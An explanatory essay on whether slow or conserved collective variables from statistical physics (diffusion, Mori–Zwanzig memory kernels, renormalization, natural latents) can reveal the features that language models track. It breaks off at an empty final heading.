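# Can slow collective variables from statistical physics identify the features a learned model tracks?

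## Slow variables in physics and features in neural networks

A collective variable is a function of many microscopic coordinates that summarises a system, such as the total energy of a gas or the magnetisation of a block of iron. Some collective variables change far more slowly than the parts they summarise. Much of the success of statistical physics, the study of systems with very many parts, comes from these slow variables, because a physicist who knows them can write equations for them alone and average over the rest.

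Trained neural networks pose a seemingly similar problem. A language model turns each piece of text into thousands of numbers with no assigned meaning, and researchers who want to understand the model have to work out which combinations of those numbers represent something. One proposal is to use existing tools from physics to find the combinations that change slowly. Whether this works depends on what "slow" means in each setting and what it takes for a network to represent something.

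### A box of gas

The microstate of a box of 10²³ molecules is the full list of their positions and momenta. The box's dynamics is the rule that turns the microstate at one moment into the microstate at the next, which for a simple gas means Newton's laws. Tong (2012) points out in *Kinetic Theory*, a set of Cambridge lecture notes, that most of the box's possible states are hopelessly complicated and vanish almost at once. The sensible aim is to find features of the motion that persist.

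*Machine Learning of Slow Collective Variables and Enhanced Sampling via Spatial Techniques* (Gökdemir and Rydzewski, 2024) defines collective variables as a set of functions of the microscopic coordinates, with far fewer functions than coordinates. This definition is broad enough to include useless variables, such as the average height of every seventh molecule. Useful collective variables differ from useless ones in how long their values persist.

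At atmospheric pressure, a molecule travels about 10⁻⁷ metres between collisions, according to Tong, and its typical speed at room temperature is near 100 metres per second, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. So it collides roughly once every billionth of a second. Anything that collisions can alter, such as an excess of molecules flying to the left at unusually high speed, disappears within a few billionths of a second.

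However, collisions cannot change a conserved quantity, which is a function of the state that stays constant under the dynamics. An elastic collision conserves five such quantities, according to the same MIT OpenCourseWare course: the number of particles, the three components of momentum and the kinetic energy. If one corner of the box is hot, collisions there only pass the extra energy between particles. The corner cools as energy moves out of it, which takes time. Glorioso and Liu (2018) state the general rule in *Lectures on non-equilibrium effective field theories and fluctuating hydrodynamics*. Non-conserved quantities settle locally within a short relaxation time, but a disturbance in a conserved quantity can fade only through transport, and the time this takes grows without limit as the disturbance gets wider.

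In Tong's formulas, energy spreads by diffusion, with a diffusion constant of about l²/τ, where l is the distance between collisions and τ the time between them. Spreading over a distance L therefore takes about τ(L/l)². For one centimetre that comes to some ten seconds, or ten billion collision times. Such a wide gap between fast and slow rates is called timescale separation. The energy in each corner of a sealed box changes slowly and the total energy doesn't change at all, so a conserved quantity is the limiting case of a slow variable. *Hydrodynamic noise in one dimension* (2025) sets out the principle that once the fast quantities have settled, every local observable is a fixed function of the conserved densities. A handful of numbers per region can then stand in for the whole microstate.

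A variable can also be slow without any conservation law behind it. Glorioso and Liu give the case of a material tuned to a critical point, where the order parameter (the quantity that distinguishes the two phases) relaxes unusually slowly. Another case, central to Gökdemir and Rydzewski's review, is a molecule with two stable shapes and an energy barrier between them. It jitters constantly within one shape and flips to the other only rarely. Write p(x, t) for the probability of finding the molecule in configuration x at time t. Then

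p(x, t) = φ₀(x) + a₁e^(−μ₁t) φ₁(x) + a₂e^(−μ₂t) φ₂(x) + …

Here φ₀ is the equilibrium distribution, and each later term is a mode, a pattern that decays at its own rate μ and so lasts for about 1/μ. For the two-shaped molecule, μ₁ is tiny because it is the rate for the rare flips, and the other rates are large. Analysts use this spectral gap between μ₁ and μ₂ to decide how many slow variables to keep. Text has no obvious counterpart to the conservation of energy, so the flipping molecule is probably the closer model for what follows.

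### Inside a language model

A language model predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word, from the tokens before it. Most current ones are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers. The activation at a given layer and token position is the vector of numbers that the network holds there; in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the main vector has 2,304 entries. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, write this vector as a running sum:

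h(ℓ) = h(0) + [update from layer 1] + … + [update from layer ℓ]

The first term, h(0), encodes the token itself. Each layer then adds an update from attention, which moves information between positions, and from a small network that processes each position separately. The residual stream is the running sum of these terms.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) gives a sentence that shows two very different kinds: "Photosynthesis is the process by which plants convert sunlight into energy." The topic is plant biology throughout the sentence, but the current word is a plural noun at "plants" and no longer one at "convert." The topic changes slowly, like the temperature in a corner of the box, while the identity of the current word changes quickly, like the velocity of one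 molecule.

The vector doesn't necessarily have a separate number for either property. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers treat a feature as a direction in activation space. The further the activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. Barez and colleagues regard this as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

Researchers find such directions in two main ways. If they already know which property they are looking for, they can train a probe, a simple model that predicts that property from activations. Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023) did this for topic in *Deep de Finetti*. They generated artificial documents from known mixtures of five topics, trained a small transformer to predict the words, froze it, and fitted a linear probe to its activations. The probe correctly identified the dominant topic in 83%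 of documents in the easiest setting and about 71% in the hardest, where topics were most evenly mixed.

The other way, using a sparse autoencoder (SAE), needs no labels. An SAE rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Bhalla and colleagues used dictionaries of about 16,000 directions, with about 20 active per token. A person then inspects the texts on which each direction is active. Standard SAEs process each token separately and tend to find word-level patterns, such as "The" at the start of a sentence. This is one reason researchers developed newer SAEs with a time dimension.

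Neither tool shows that the network uses what the tool finds. To test this, researchers intervene by changing an activation and observing the effect on the output. For example, they could add the plant-biology direction while the model reads a recipe and check whether "leaf" and "root" become more likely as next words.

### When a network tracks a property

A network tracks a property if a simple map can recover the property from the activations as the input unfolds, and if changing the property in the activations changes the output in the corresponding way. Both conditions come, with small changes, from *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025), which aims to give the loose phrase "world model" a testable meaning.

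Their standard example is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons turned out to measure whether the review was favourable, which met the first condition. When the researchers fixed the neuron's value, the network wrote negative text at zero and positive text at one. This met the second condition, at least for the tone of the output, since the neuron does not determine which character comes next.

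The "simple map" clause matters because a complicated enough map can extract almost any information from almost any activation. The second condition rules out information that is present in an activation but that the network doesn't use. Suppose an activation has two halves, and later layers use only the second. A probe could find a perfect record of the topic in the first half, but that record wouldn't affect what the network does. Li and colleagues think such cases are likely in practice, since large vectors give a linear probe many dimensions to work with.

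Philosophers and neuroscientists make much the same distinction between information a system carries and information it uses. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) lists three criteria for representation: an internal state carries information about a property, the system uses that information for its task, and the state could misrepresent the property. *Use and usability* (2026) argues that even easily decoded information in one brain area may not count as a representation if it never reaches the rest of the system. The misrepresentation criterion is stricter than the two conditions for tracking, but an intervention can partly test it. If researchers write the wrong topic into the activations, the network should make errors consistent with that topic.

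A probe can also succeed because the property is easy to read from the raw input, and slow variables are especially prone to this problem. Li and colleagues therefore count a property as learned only if no equally simple map can read it from the input. Topic does badly on this test, at least in artificial data. In the hardest of Zhang and colleagues' settings, a matrix of word embeddings trained together with the probe, with no language model, reached 79%, compared with 71% for the transformer's activations. This is unsurprising, since the documents were bags of words and word counts reveal the topic. Training the transformer did matter, because activations from a transformer trained on one set of topics worked poorly on documents built from another. Still, a successful probe for topic is weak evidence about the network until someone has run the same probe on the input.

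### Three kinds of time

A variable is slow only relative to some clock, and a neural network offers three.

The most natural way to define time for a neural network is by the order of the data, where one step is the next token of a text or the next frame of a video. An analyst compares activations at two positions, and the distance between the positions is the lag time. With time defined this way, the topic of a text changes slowly while the current word changes quickly.

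Depth gives another time axis, with the token position fixed and each step going from one layer to the next. The ranking of the two properties can now reverse. The current word enters the residual stream at h(0), and because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, the word's identity stays there unless some layer writes an update that cancels it. The topic may appear only partway up, because attention has to gather it from earlier positions. Because the stream is a running sum, a direction that no layer writes to is also perfectly conserved along depth, whether or not the network uses it.

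Finally, time can be measured in training steps, each of which adjusts the network's weights. Barez and colleagues survey research on how features form, consolidate and drift over training, sometimes with abrupt transitions. A variable that changes slowly over training describes the network's history but has little to do with what the finished network tracks as it processes a document, so the order of the data and the order of the layers are most relevant to the question.

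Neither moving along a text nor moving through a network's layers exactly matches how a gas evolves. Molecules in a sealed box follow one fixed rule, and nothing enters from outside. Each step along a text brings in a new token from outside, and each layer applies a different function.

### The chain of reasoning

The case for carrying the physics over to networks runs through four links:

1. The world that produces the data has slow variables.
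2. Those variables carry most of the information that one part of the data gives about a distant part.
3. A good predictor therefore represents them in its activations.
4. A method that finds slow directions in activations therefore finds features.

Each link is plausible, and each can fail while the others hold.

For text, the evidence for the first comes from linguistics. Bhalla and colleagues cite work according to which meaning stays similar across a document while syntax depends mostly on nearby words. They build their method on the assumption that high-level properties are nearly constant within a sequence. That assumption fails for a chat log that changes subject every few lines.

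The second link is mistaken because lasting a long time and being informative at long range are different properties, even though they often go together. A stray formatting habit may persist through an entire document but help predict very little. In a chess game, whose turn it is changes with every move, yet it can be predicted perfectly a hundred moves ahead.

For the third link Zhang and colleagues offer an argument from probability theory. Suppose the order of the words did not matter. A theorem that extends the work of Bruno de Finetti then gives

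p(next word | words so far) = ∫ p(next word | θ) p(θ | words so far) dθ

where θ is a hidden quantity that stays fixed for the whole document, such as its mix of topics. A model that gets the left side right behaves as if it had inferred θ from the words so far and then predicted from θ. Word order does matter in real text, so the result applies to topic only approximately. It also concerns what the model computes and leaves open how. Li and colleagues observe that a lookup table could predict the boards of tic-tac-toe perfectly with nothing inside it that deserves the name of a model.

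The fourth link matters most and is the easiest to break. A direction in the activations can be slow because it encodes the topic, because it encodes how far into the document the current token is, or because nothing in the network uses it. Only an intervention can distinguish these cases. Even if every slow direction were a tracked feature, many tracked features would not be slow. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) let an SAE learn a separate timescale for each of its 16,384 features, and most turned out to be fast, with only a small minority slow.

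## How physics eliminates fast variables

To write equations for slow variables alone, physicists have to identify which variables are slow and then work out how the fast ones affect them. The second step is harder, because ignoring the fast variables usually gives the wrong answer.

### Why some variables are slow

A short calculation shows why energy spreads so slowly through the box of gas. Let n be the density of a conserved quantity, such as the energy per unit length of a metal rod, and j its current. Since n changes only by flow, ∂n/∂t = −∂j/∂x. When the quantity diffuses, the current runs from high density to low in proportion to the gradient, so j = −D ∂n/∂x, where D is the diffusion constant. Together these give the diffusion equation:

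∂n/∂t = D ∂²n/∂x²

Suppose the density has a ripple of the form a(t) cos(kx), where the wavenumber k is 2π divided by the wavelength. Putting this into the equation gives da/dt = −Dk²a, so the ripple decays at rate Dk². Doubling the wavelength halves k and quadruples the ripple's lifetime, because the energy must travel twice as far with half the gradient driving it. If some local process destroyed the quantity at a rate Γ, the ripple would decay at rate Γ + Dk², and even the longest ripple would last no more than about 1/Γ.

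Near a critical point, Γ itself becomes small. The standard example is the Ising model, a grid of spins that each point up or down and have lower energy when they match their neighbours. As the temperature T approaches the critical value T_c, the force that restores the magnetisation to equilibrium weakens, and the spins become correlated over longer distances. The correlation length grows as |T − T_c|^(−ν), with ν = 1 in two dimensions, so halving the distance to T_c doubles the correlation length. The relaxation time grows faster, roughly as the correlation length to a power slightly above 2 when spins flip one at a time.

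A molecule with two stable shapes flips between them at a rate proportional to e^(−ΔE/kT), where ΔE is the height of the energy barrier between the shapes and kT is the thermal energy. A barrier of 10 kT makes the rate about 22,000 times lower than it would be with no barrier. The topic of a document often changes in a similar way, staying the same for pages and then switching within a sentence.

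### The Mori–Zwanzig projection

The simplest equation for a slow variable in fast surroundings describes a speck of dust in water. Zwanzig (2001), in *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*, begins with friction, which slows the speck in proportion to its velocity. Friction alone would bring it to rest, but a speck in warm water never stops jiggling, so the equation also needs a random force. Both forces come from the same water molecules, and the fluctuation–dissipation theorem determines the strength of the random force from the friction and temperature. The slow variable need not describe a particle, and Zwanzig's other example is the fluctuating concentration of a chemical in a reacting mixture.

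In *Transport, Collective Motion, and Brownian Motion* (Mori, 1965), the exact equations of motion of a many-particle system take a generalised form of this dust-speck equation. Together with earlier work by Zwanzig and Sadao Nakajima, this became the Mori–Zwanzig formalism. The version in *Projection operators in statistical mechanics* (te Vrugt and Wittkowski, 2020) starts with a choice of variable, A, and a way to measure how strongly any other quantity X is related to it. Write (X, A) for the average of X times A at equilibrium. The projection of X onto A is then

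PX = [(X, A) / (A, A)] A

This is the same calculation as linear regression. PX is the best prediction of X as a multiple of A, and the remainder, X − PX, is uncorrelated with A.

The next step is to project the rate of change of A. The predictable part is some constant Ω times the present value of A. The remainder depends on the eliminated variables, and it affects A in two ways as time passes. Part of it stays uncorrelated with the starting value of A and acts as noise, F(t). The rest is an echo: A influenced the eliminated variables earlier, and they now act back on A. Collecting the pieces gives

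dA/dt = ΩA(t) + ∫₀ᵗ K(s) A(t − s) ds + F(t)

where the memory kernel K(s) measures how strongly the value of A a time s ago affects its rate of change now. With several chosen variables, Ω and K become matrices.

The equation so far is exact, but it is no simpler than the original dynamics, because calculating F(t) exactly requires the full microstate at the start. Two replacements make the equation useful. The first replaces F(t) with a random process that has suitable statistics. The second replaces the memory integral with a constant times A(t), where the constant is the total area under K. This works if K(s) dies away before A has had time to change, because A(t − s) is then nearly A(t). Physicists call the second replacement the Markovian approximation, after the term for random processes without memory.

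Realistic long-term behaviour requires some randomness, so dropping the noise as well can be a mistake. *Stochasticity and probabilistic trajectory scoring are essential for data-driven closures* (Brolly, 2026) proves that deterministic reduced models of chaotic systems lose natural variability when researchers tune them to match long trajectories.

The formalism also has a weakness that matters for neural networks, because Mori's equation holds for practically any variable of any system of the usual kind. *Generalised Langevin Dynamics* (Widder and Schilling, 2026) rederives the equation with basic calculus and no projection, and concludes from this generality that it reveals no non-trivial structure in the dynamics. The memory kernel contains the same information as the variable's autocorrelation, the correlation between its value now and its value later. Even an arbitrary variable, such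 as the average height of every seventh molecule, has a Mori equation. Applying the method to the layers of a network, as some researchers have, should therefore give an equation of this form whether or not the chosen direction means anything, and a good variable is distinguished instead by its short memory.

Zwanzig's projection replaces the regression line with the conditional average of X given A, which allows curved relationships. However, Widder and Schilling note that nobody has yet proved in general that the resulting noise term is well defined.

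### A worked example

Two coupled equations are enough to show all three terms:

dx/dt = −0.2x + y

dy/dt = x − 10y

Left alone, y would decay fifty times as fast as x, so y is the variable to eliminate. Solving its equation gives y(t) = e^(−10t) y(0) + ∫₀ᵗ e^(−10s) x(t − s) ds, and substituting this into the equation for x gives

dx/dt = −0.2x(t) + ∫₀ᵗ e^(−10s) x(t − s) ds + e^(−10t) y(0)

The term −0.2x(t) is instantaneous, the integral is the memory, and the last term acts as the noise, because it depends on a starting value of y that an observer of x doesn't know. With only one eliminated variable, the noise term soon fades. In a real fluid, a vast number of eliminated variables keep it from fading.

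The memory kernel e^(−10s) falls below 1% of its starting value within half a unit of time, while x takes about ten units to decay, so the Markovian approximation should work well. The area under the kernel is 0.1, so the equation becomes dx/dt = −0.2x + 0.1x = −0.1x. The exact decay rates r solve r² − 10.2r + 1 = 0, and the smaller one is 0.099. Ignoring y would have given a rate of 0.2, about twice the true rate.

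To see the approximation fail, let y slow down. Replace the second equation with dy/dt = γ(0.1x − y), which is the original equation when γ = 10. The kernel becomes 0.1γe^(−γs), and its area is 0.1 whatever the value of γ. The approximation therefore always predicts a decay rate of 0.1, while the exact rate changes:

| Fast rate γ | Exact slow rate | Exact fast rate | Error of the memoryless prediction |
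|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0990 | 10.1 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.0901 | 1.11 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.0807 | 0.619 | 24% |
| 0.2 | 0.0586 | 0.341 | 71% |

At γ = 0.2, x and y decay equally fast on their own, and no single rate would make the approximation accurate. If y starts at zero, half of x decays at the exact slow rate and half at the exact fast rate, so x doesn't decay as a simple exponential. The solution is to keep both variables.

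Even in the original system, x was not quite the best choice. The combination x + 0.101y decays at a rate of 0.099 with no memory and no noise (the coefficients are rounded). The memory arose because x contains a little of the fast mode. More generally, Widder and Schilling point out that the memory term measures the coupling between the chosen variables and the discarded ones, and they construct a projection onto slow variables that makes this term vanish. A long memory can therefore be a sign that the analyst chose slightly the wrong variable, which is one reason to estimate the slow modes themselves from data.

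### What makes a set of variables good

The Mori–Zwanzig formalism gives no help in choosing variables. As te Vrugt and Wittkowski stress, the memory is short only if the chosen set contains every slow variable. For a fluid, a reasonable set is the densities of mass, momentum and energy. A physicist who kept only the mass density would be wrongly assuming that the other two relax quickly.

Gökdemir and Rydzewski list further criteria for a molecule's collective variables. The variables should distinguish the long-lived states and identify the transitions between them, and each should describe a different slow mode. Their dynamics should preferably be memoryless. They should also be smooth, so that a simulation can push the molecule along them.

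A variable can distinguish the states perfectly and still get the dynamics wrong. Sule, Mehta and Cameron (2025), in *Learning collective variables that preserve transition rates*, illustrate this with an example that Frédéric Legoll and Tony Lelièvre published in 2010. A particle moves in two dimensions with energy

V = (x² − 1)² + 100(x² + y − 1)²

The large second term holds the particle close to the curve y = 1 − x², and the small first term creates two resting places on that curve, at x = 1 and x = −1. The obvious collective variable is x, and an alternative is x·e^(−2y). Both equal 1 in one resting place and −1 in the other, so they identify the particle's state equally well. But when Legoll and Lelièvre used each to build a memoryless equation and predict how long the particle stays in a resting place, the error was 23% with x and less than 1% with x·e^(−2y).

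The two variables differ in how they respond to fast vibrations. The strong force pushes the particle back towards the curve along the direction (2x, 1), which is partly horizontal, so the vibrations also change x. To first order, movement in that direction doesn't change x·e^(−2y). This variable therefore meets what Sule and colleagues call the orthogonality condition, which requires the gradient of the collective variable to be perpendicular to the gradient of the stiff part of the energy. A probe that classifies a network's activations correctly has passed only the easier test, which x also passes.

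Sule and colleagues then trained neural networks to find a variable that meets the condition for butane, a chain of four carbon atoms with ten hydrogens. Butane's 42 coordinates have one important slow motion, a twist about the central carbon bond. The twist angle θ takes the molecule between a straight shape, called anti, and two bent ones, called gauche. A full simulation gave the rate of anti-to-gauche transitions, and the team compared it with the rates that several collective variables predict:

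| Collective variable | Transitions per 100 picoseconds |
|---|---|
| Full simulation | 1.13 ± 0.08 |
| (sin θ, cos θ) | 1.19 |
| Learned variable | 1.25 |
| θ | 1.41 |
| cos θ | 1.52 |

The learned variable overestimates the rate by about 11%, compared with roughly 25% for the twist angle, the textbook choice. It is less accurate than the hand-made pair of sine and cosine. The worst choice, cos θ, assigns the same value to the two gauche shapes, so it merges two distinct states. All the errors are overestimates. This fits a general result, cited by Sule and colleagues, that a reduced description of this kind can never underestimate the rate. The estimate is exact when the variable is the committor, the probability that the molecule will reach the second state before returning to the first, but computing the committor requires solving the original high-dimensional problem.

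The learned result also depended heavily on how the researchers prepared the data. When they aligned the molecules differently, the same procedure produced a variable that did not separate the anti and gauche states. One representation built from the carbon atoms alone recovered only cos θ, but the two gauche shapes could be distinguished with a similar representation that included the hydrogens, which analysts routinely discard. The researchers tried only butane, so the method's reliability on larger molecules is unknown.

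### Coarse-graining by length

Renormalization eliminates variables in order of length scale rather than timescale. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues want to adapt it to neural networks. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026), they divide each step into coarse-graining and rescaling. In the Ising model, coarse-graining can mean replacing each square block of spins with a single spin. Rescaling then shrinks the new grid back to the original spacing, so that it looks like an Ising model with somewhat different interactions. Repeating the step traces a path, called a flow, through the space of possible models.

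Some models, called fixed points, do not change under this step. A small departure from a fixed point grows or shrinks by a factor of b^y at each step, where b is the width of a block and y depends on the kind of departure, or direction. A direction is relevant if y is positive, irrelevant if y is negative, and marginal if y is close to zero. In the two-dimensional Ising model, a departure from the critical temperature has y = 1. With blocks two spins wide, it doubles at every step and grows about a thousandfold in ten steps. A departure with y = −2 would shrink about a millionfold in ten steps.

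The geometry of the grid is "irrelevant" only in a narrow sense. It affects the critical temperature but not exponents such as ν, which describe behaviour near that temperature. Systems that differ only in irrelevant ways flow to the same fixed point and share the same exponents, so physicists group them into one universality class. The Ising class includes some magnets and some metal alloys.

Ordering variables by length and ordering them by time often give similar results, because longer ripples in a diffusing quantity also decay more slowly. But butane's slow variable is an angle inside one small molecule, so it isn't large-scale in any useful sense. Anyone who applies these ideas to a network has to decide which ordering to use.

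### A coarse-graining learned from data

Physicists normally choose the rule for replacing a block of spins by hand. In 2018 Maciej Koch-Janusz and Zohar Ringel trained a neural network to find one. Freeborn (2026), in *Certifying Learned Variables*, describes the set-up. The network received sample configurations of the two-dimensional Ising model but no formula for the energy and no target exponent. It compressed a small block of spins into a variable h, and training adjusted the compression to maximise the mutual information between h and the distant spins E:

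I(h; E) = Σ p(h, e) log [ p(h, e) / (p(h) p(e)) ]

This quantity is zero when h and E are independent and grows as h becomes more informative about E. The calculation excluded the spins in a buffer around the block. Otherwise, the network could have scored well by recording details at the block's edge that help predict only the nearest neighbours.

The network learned majority rule, the standard choice for a magnet, in which the new spin points the way most of the spins in the block do. Applying the rule repeatedly gave an estimate for ν of 1.0 ± 0.15, compared with the exact value of 1. That estimate is imprecise and majority rule is easy to guess, so a later result for dimers, tiles that each cover two neighbouring sites of a grid, is more impressive. The large-scale theory of dimers uses a smoothly varying height that doesn't appear in the tiles themselves. The same general method recovered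 this height and estimated its scaling dimension, which describes how it changes with length scale, as 1.00037, compared with the theoretical value of 1.

The training objective in these experiments rewards information about distant places and does not depend on time. The experiments support the claim that long-range information can reveal a system's important variables, which is different from the claim that slowness can.

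### When to trust a learned variable

Freeborn mainly asks what entitles a researcher to treat a learned variable as part of the physics, rather than as a proxy that happens to predict well. Snow was such a proxy in a well-known image classifier, which used it to tell wolves from huskies and worked until the background changed. Freeborn proposes that a variable is genuine if its relationship to the behaviour it governs holds under every change that ought to be irrelevant. The variable is certified when there is good reason to believe that the relationship holds in this way, provided that the list of irrelevant changes doesn't depend on where the variable happened to succeed.

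The learned Ising variable passes this test. Renormalization theory specifies which changes are irrelevant. A 2021 theorem by Amit Gordon and colleagues shows that, under suitable conditions, this kind of compression keeps the quantities whose correlations fade most slowly with distance. The method's estimates of known exponents confirm that it works in practice. None of these arguments depends on recognising the learned rule as majority rule.

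Freeborn's contrasting case is softness, a learned quantity that predicts which particles in a glass-forming liquid are about to move. It is a weighted sum of measurements of a particle's surroundings, so it has the form of a linear probe. About 90% of particles on the verge of rearranging have positive softness. However, physicists disagree about the theory of glasses, and nobody can say which changes of material or preparation should leave the relationship intact. Freeborn also cites a 2024 test in a simple model where the true energy barriers were known. With realistic amounts of data, the procedure used to learn softness predicted well but consistently underestimated the barriers. Freeborn concludes that softness is uncertified, which doesn't mean it is a proxy.

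This standard is hard to meet when no established theory exists, which is when a learned variable is most valuable. Physicists could certify the Ising variable because they had understood the Ising model for decades, but features of language models are closer to softness. Freeborn allows a weaker certificate, in which researchers predict in advance which changes should not matter and then test those predictions. For a direction that supposedly represents topic, they might predict that changing a document's formatting or length will not alter the effect of intervening on that direction.

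## The argument that abstractions are conserved information

In the Ising experiment, a network found the right variable by keeping the information about a block of spins that helped predict distant spins. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, argues that most human concepts arise in a similar way. In a series of online posts that began in 2020, he proposed that most information is lost before it can travel far, and that only conserved quantities survive. Anyone who has to predict distant things would then track the same few summaries. If he is right, a search for conserved or slow quantities could find both the energy of a gas and the concepts inside a trained network.

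### How chaos destroys detail

One of Wentworth's examples is a frictionless billiard table with a row of evenly spaced balls. A player aims the first ball straight down the row but gets the direction wrong by a small angle θ. If the balls have radius R and neighbouring centres are L apart, the first ball hits the second off-centre by about Lθ, and the second leaves at an angle of about (L/2R)θ. Each collision therefore multiplies the error by about L/2R. If the centres are ten diameters apart, an error of a millionth of a degree grows to several degrees in about seven collisions, after which nobody can predict where the balls will go.

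An error in the estimate of the energy doesn't grow. Someone who knows the total energy to within 1% at the start still knows it to within 1% after a million collisions. Forecasts for the distant future are therefore as uncertain as possible about everything except the energy and a few other fixed facts, such as the number of balls and the size of the table.

Strictly speaking, the lost detail still exists. The balls follow reversible laws, so a perfect record of their final state would determine how they started. But the information has moved into ever later decimal places of the positions and velocities, where no realistic measurement can recover it.

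### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth's general result, the Telephone Theorem, is named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Let M₀ be the original message and M₁, M₂, … the versions that successive players hear. Each player hears only the player before them, so anyone who knows Mₙ learns nothing more about Mₙ₊₁ from earlier versions. A sequence with this property is a Markov chain.

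No player can add information about M₀, so the mutual information I(M₀; Mₙ) never rises along the line. It also can't fall below zero, so it must approach some limit. The amount that disappears at one link is

I(M₀; Mₙ) − I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁) = I(M₀; Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁)

The right-hand side measures how much Mₙ would still reveal about M₀ to someone who already knew Mₙ₊₁. If the loss is zero, Mₙ has nothing to add, and so

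P(M₀ | Mₙ) = P(M₀ | Mₙ₊₁)

for every pair of versions that can occur together. Write fₙ(Mₙ) for the left-hand side, which lists the probabilities that a listener should assign to each possible original message after hearing Mₙ. The equation then becomes fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁). Two functions of two different messages always agree, and between them they carry everything that survives about M₀. Leon Lang, in *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*, proves this for variables with finitely many values: a link preserves all the information exactly when such a pair of functions exists.

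Half of this is true by definition, since P(M₀ | Mₙ) contains everything that Mₙ reveals about M₀. The other half holds because a quantity that can only fall, and can't fall below zero, must eventually level off. The theorem is useful because it suggests looking for functions that agree between neighbouring links, which is much easier than calculating probabilities over long distances.

The functions need not agree exactly at any particular link. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of a third, makes a small random error each time, and throws the original away. They then do the same with each new piece, and so on. No exact length is preserved, but the average length of the pieces changes less and less with each round because the errors increasingly cancel. If each cut has an error of standard deviation σ, the difference between the average and the original length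 never has a standard deviation of more than σ. In *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions*, part of the appendix to their 2023 critique of Wentworth's work, Lawrence Chan, Lang and Erik Jenner make the general point that the probability of exact agreement can be zero at every finite link even though information survives in the limit.

The links can be layers of air between a hot toaster and a distant thermometer, as well as moments in time. Each layer is cooler than the one before, so the temperature isn't constant along the chain, but fₙ can correct for the predictable part of the cooling. Conserved information therefore includes more than quantities that stay the same.

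For a gas, each link is a snapshot of all the molecules, and Wentworth identifies the conserved information as the energy, the number of molecules and the volume. The theorem gives this answer only if each step includes some randomness that scrambles the fine detail but leaves the energy unchanged. With exact snapshots and no randomness, Newton's laws determine each snapshot from any other, so no information disappears and the conserved function is the entire microstate. Chaos makes it reasonable to assume the randomness, because even a tiny disturbance is enough to scramble the fine detail.

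### From gases to concepts

Wentworth then extends the argument from physics to minds. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a post that disputes his view, summarises the natural abstraction hypothesis as the claim that many different cognitive systems should converge on some low-dimensional, predictively useful summaries. The reasoning is that a learner has limited memory and can't foresee everything it will need to predict, so it should keep the information that remains relevant at a distance. Noise and chaos determine which information that is, whatever the learner's design.

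The gas is the strongest example of this. Suppose someone wants to predict the velocity of one molecule an hour from now. The energy of the gas gives a probability distribution over velocities, and more intelligence or better measurements barely improve on it until they allow a nearly perfect simulation. Even a predictor far more capable than any human would still have to use the energy or something equivalent.

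It is less clear that this applies to trees and windows. No law of physics conserves a window, and we can conclude little from the theorem about things that last a long time but not forever. Taken literally, an infinite limit would discard the colour of a solid object, which can persist for years until someone melts or paints it. It would also discard the speed of a rotating gear, which matters to people in the same room but is useless for predicting anything in another galaxy.

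The theorem also doesn't show that the summaries are small. Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that it applies even to a chain that preserves every detail forever, where the "summary" is as large as the original. Wentworth had cited the theorem as support for low-dimensional summaries. He later accepted the criticism, explaining that he had relied on intuitions from physics, where conserved quantities are usually few. Our universe may well have few conserved quantities, but that is an empirical claim.

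A less obvious gap is that the theorem fixes one starting variable, M₀, and describes only the information that later links contain about it. A different M₀ may need a different summary. A learner predicting thousands of distant variables might therefore need thousands of summaries, and two learners predicting different variables might share few of them.

### Natural latents

Wentworth's more recent work drops the infinite chain. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. Alice and Bob may explain the observations with different latents, which are variables in a model that nobody observes directly. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, if all she knows about his latent is that it fully explains the relationship between X₁ and X₂.

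Their answer is that Alice's latent, Λ, must satisfy two conditions:

- **Mediation:** P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ). Once Λ is known, neither observation helps to predict the other.
- **Redundancy:** Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Either observation is enough to work out Λ.

A latent that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, with X₁ and X₂ as the detailed states of two well-separated regions. Measuring either region gives the temperature, and anyone who knows the temperature learns nothing about one region's molecules by examining the other's.

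Bob's latent must contain everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common, because it mediates between them. Alice can compute her latent from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, so it consists entirely of information that X₁ and X₂ share. Bob's latent therefore determines Alice's. The conditions are also necessary, because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent. If Alice's latent is a function of any latent Bob chooses, it must be a function of each observation separately.

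Redundancy has the same form as the Telephone Theorem's constraint, in which a function of one variable always equals a function of another. An exact natural latent exists only if X₁ and X₂ satisfy such a constraint and are independent once its value is known. This is rare, so Wentworth and Lorell also allow small errors. For redundancy, they require that each observation leave at most ε bits of uncertainty about Λ.

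One of their examples shows how the conditions can conflict. Carol flips a coin in two batches of 1,000, with every possible bias equally likely beforehand. The bias mediates between the two batches, but it can't be determined exactly from either one. The more common side comes much closer to being redundant, since seeing one batch leaves, on average, only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side was more common in the other. But the more common side doesn't mediate, because 900 heads in one batch also makes about 900 heads likely in the other. Some systems have no useful natural latent, even approximately.

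### What the guarantee leaves out

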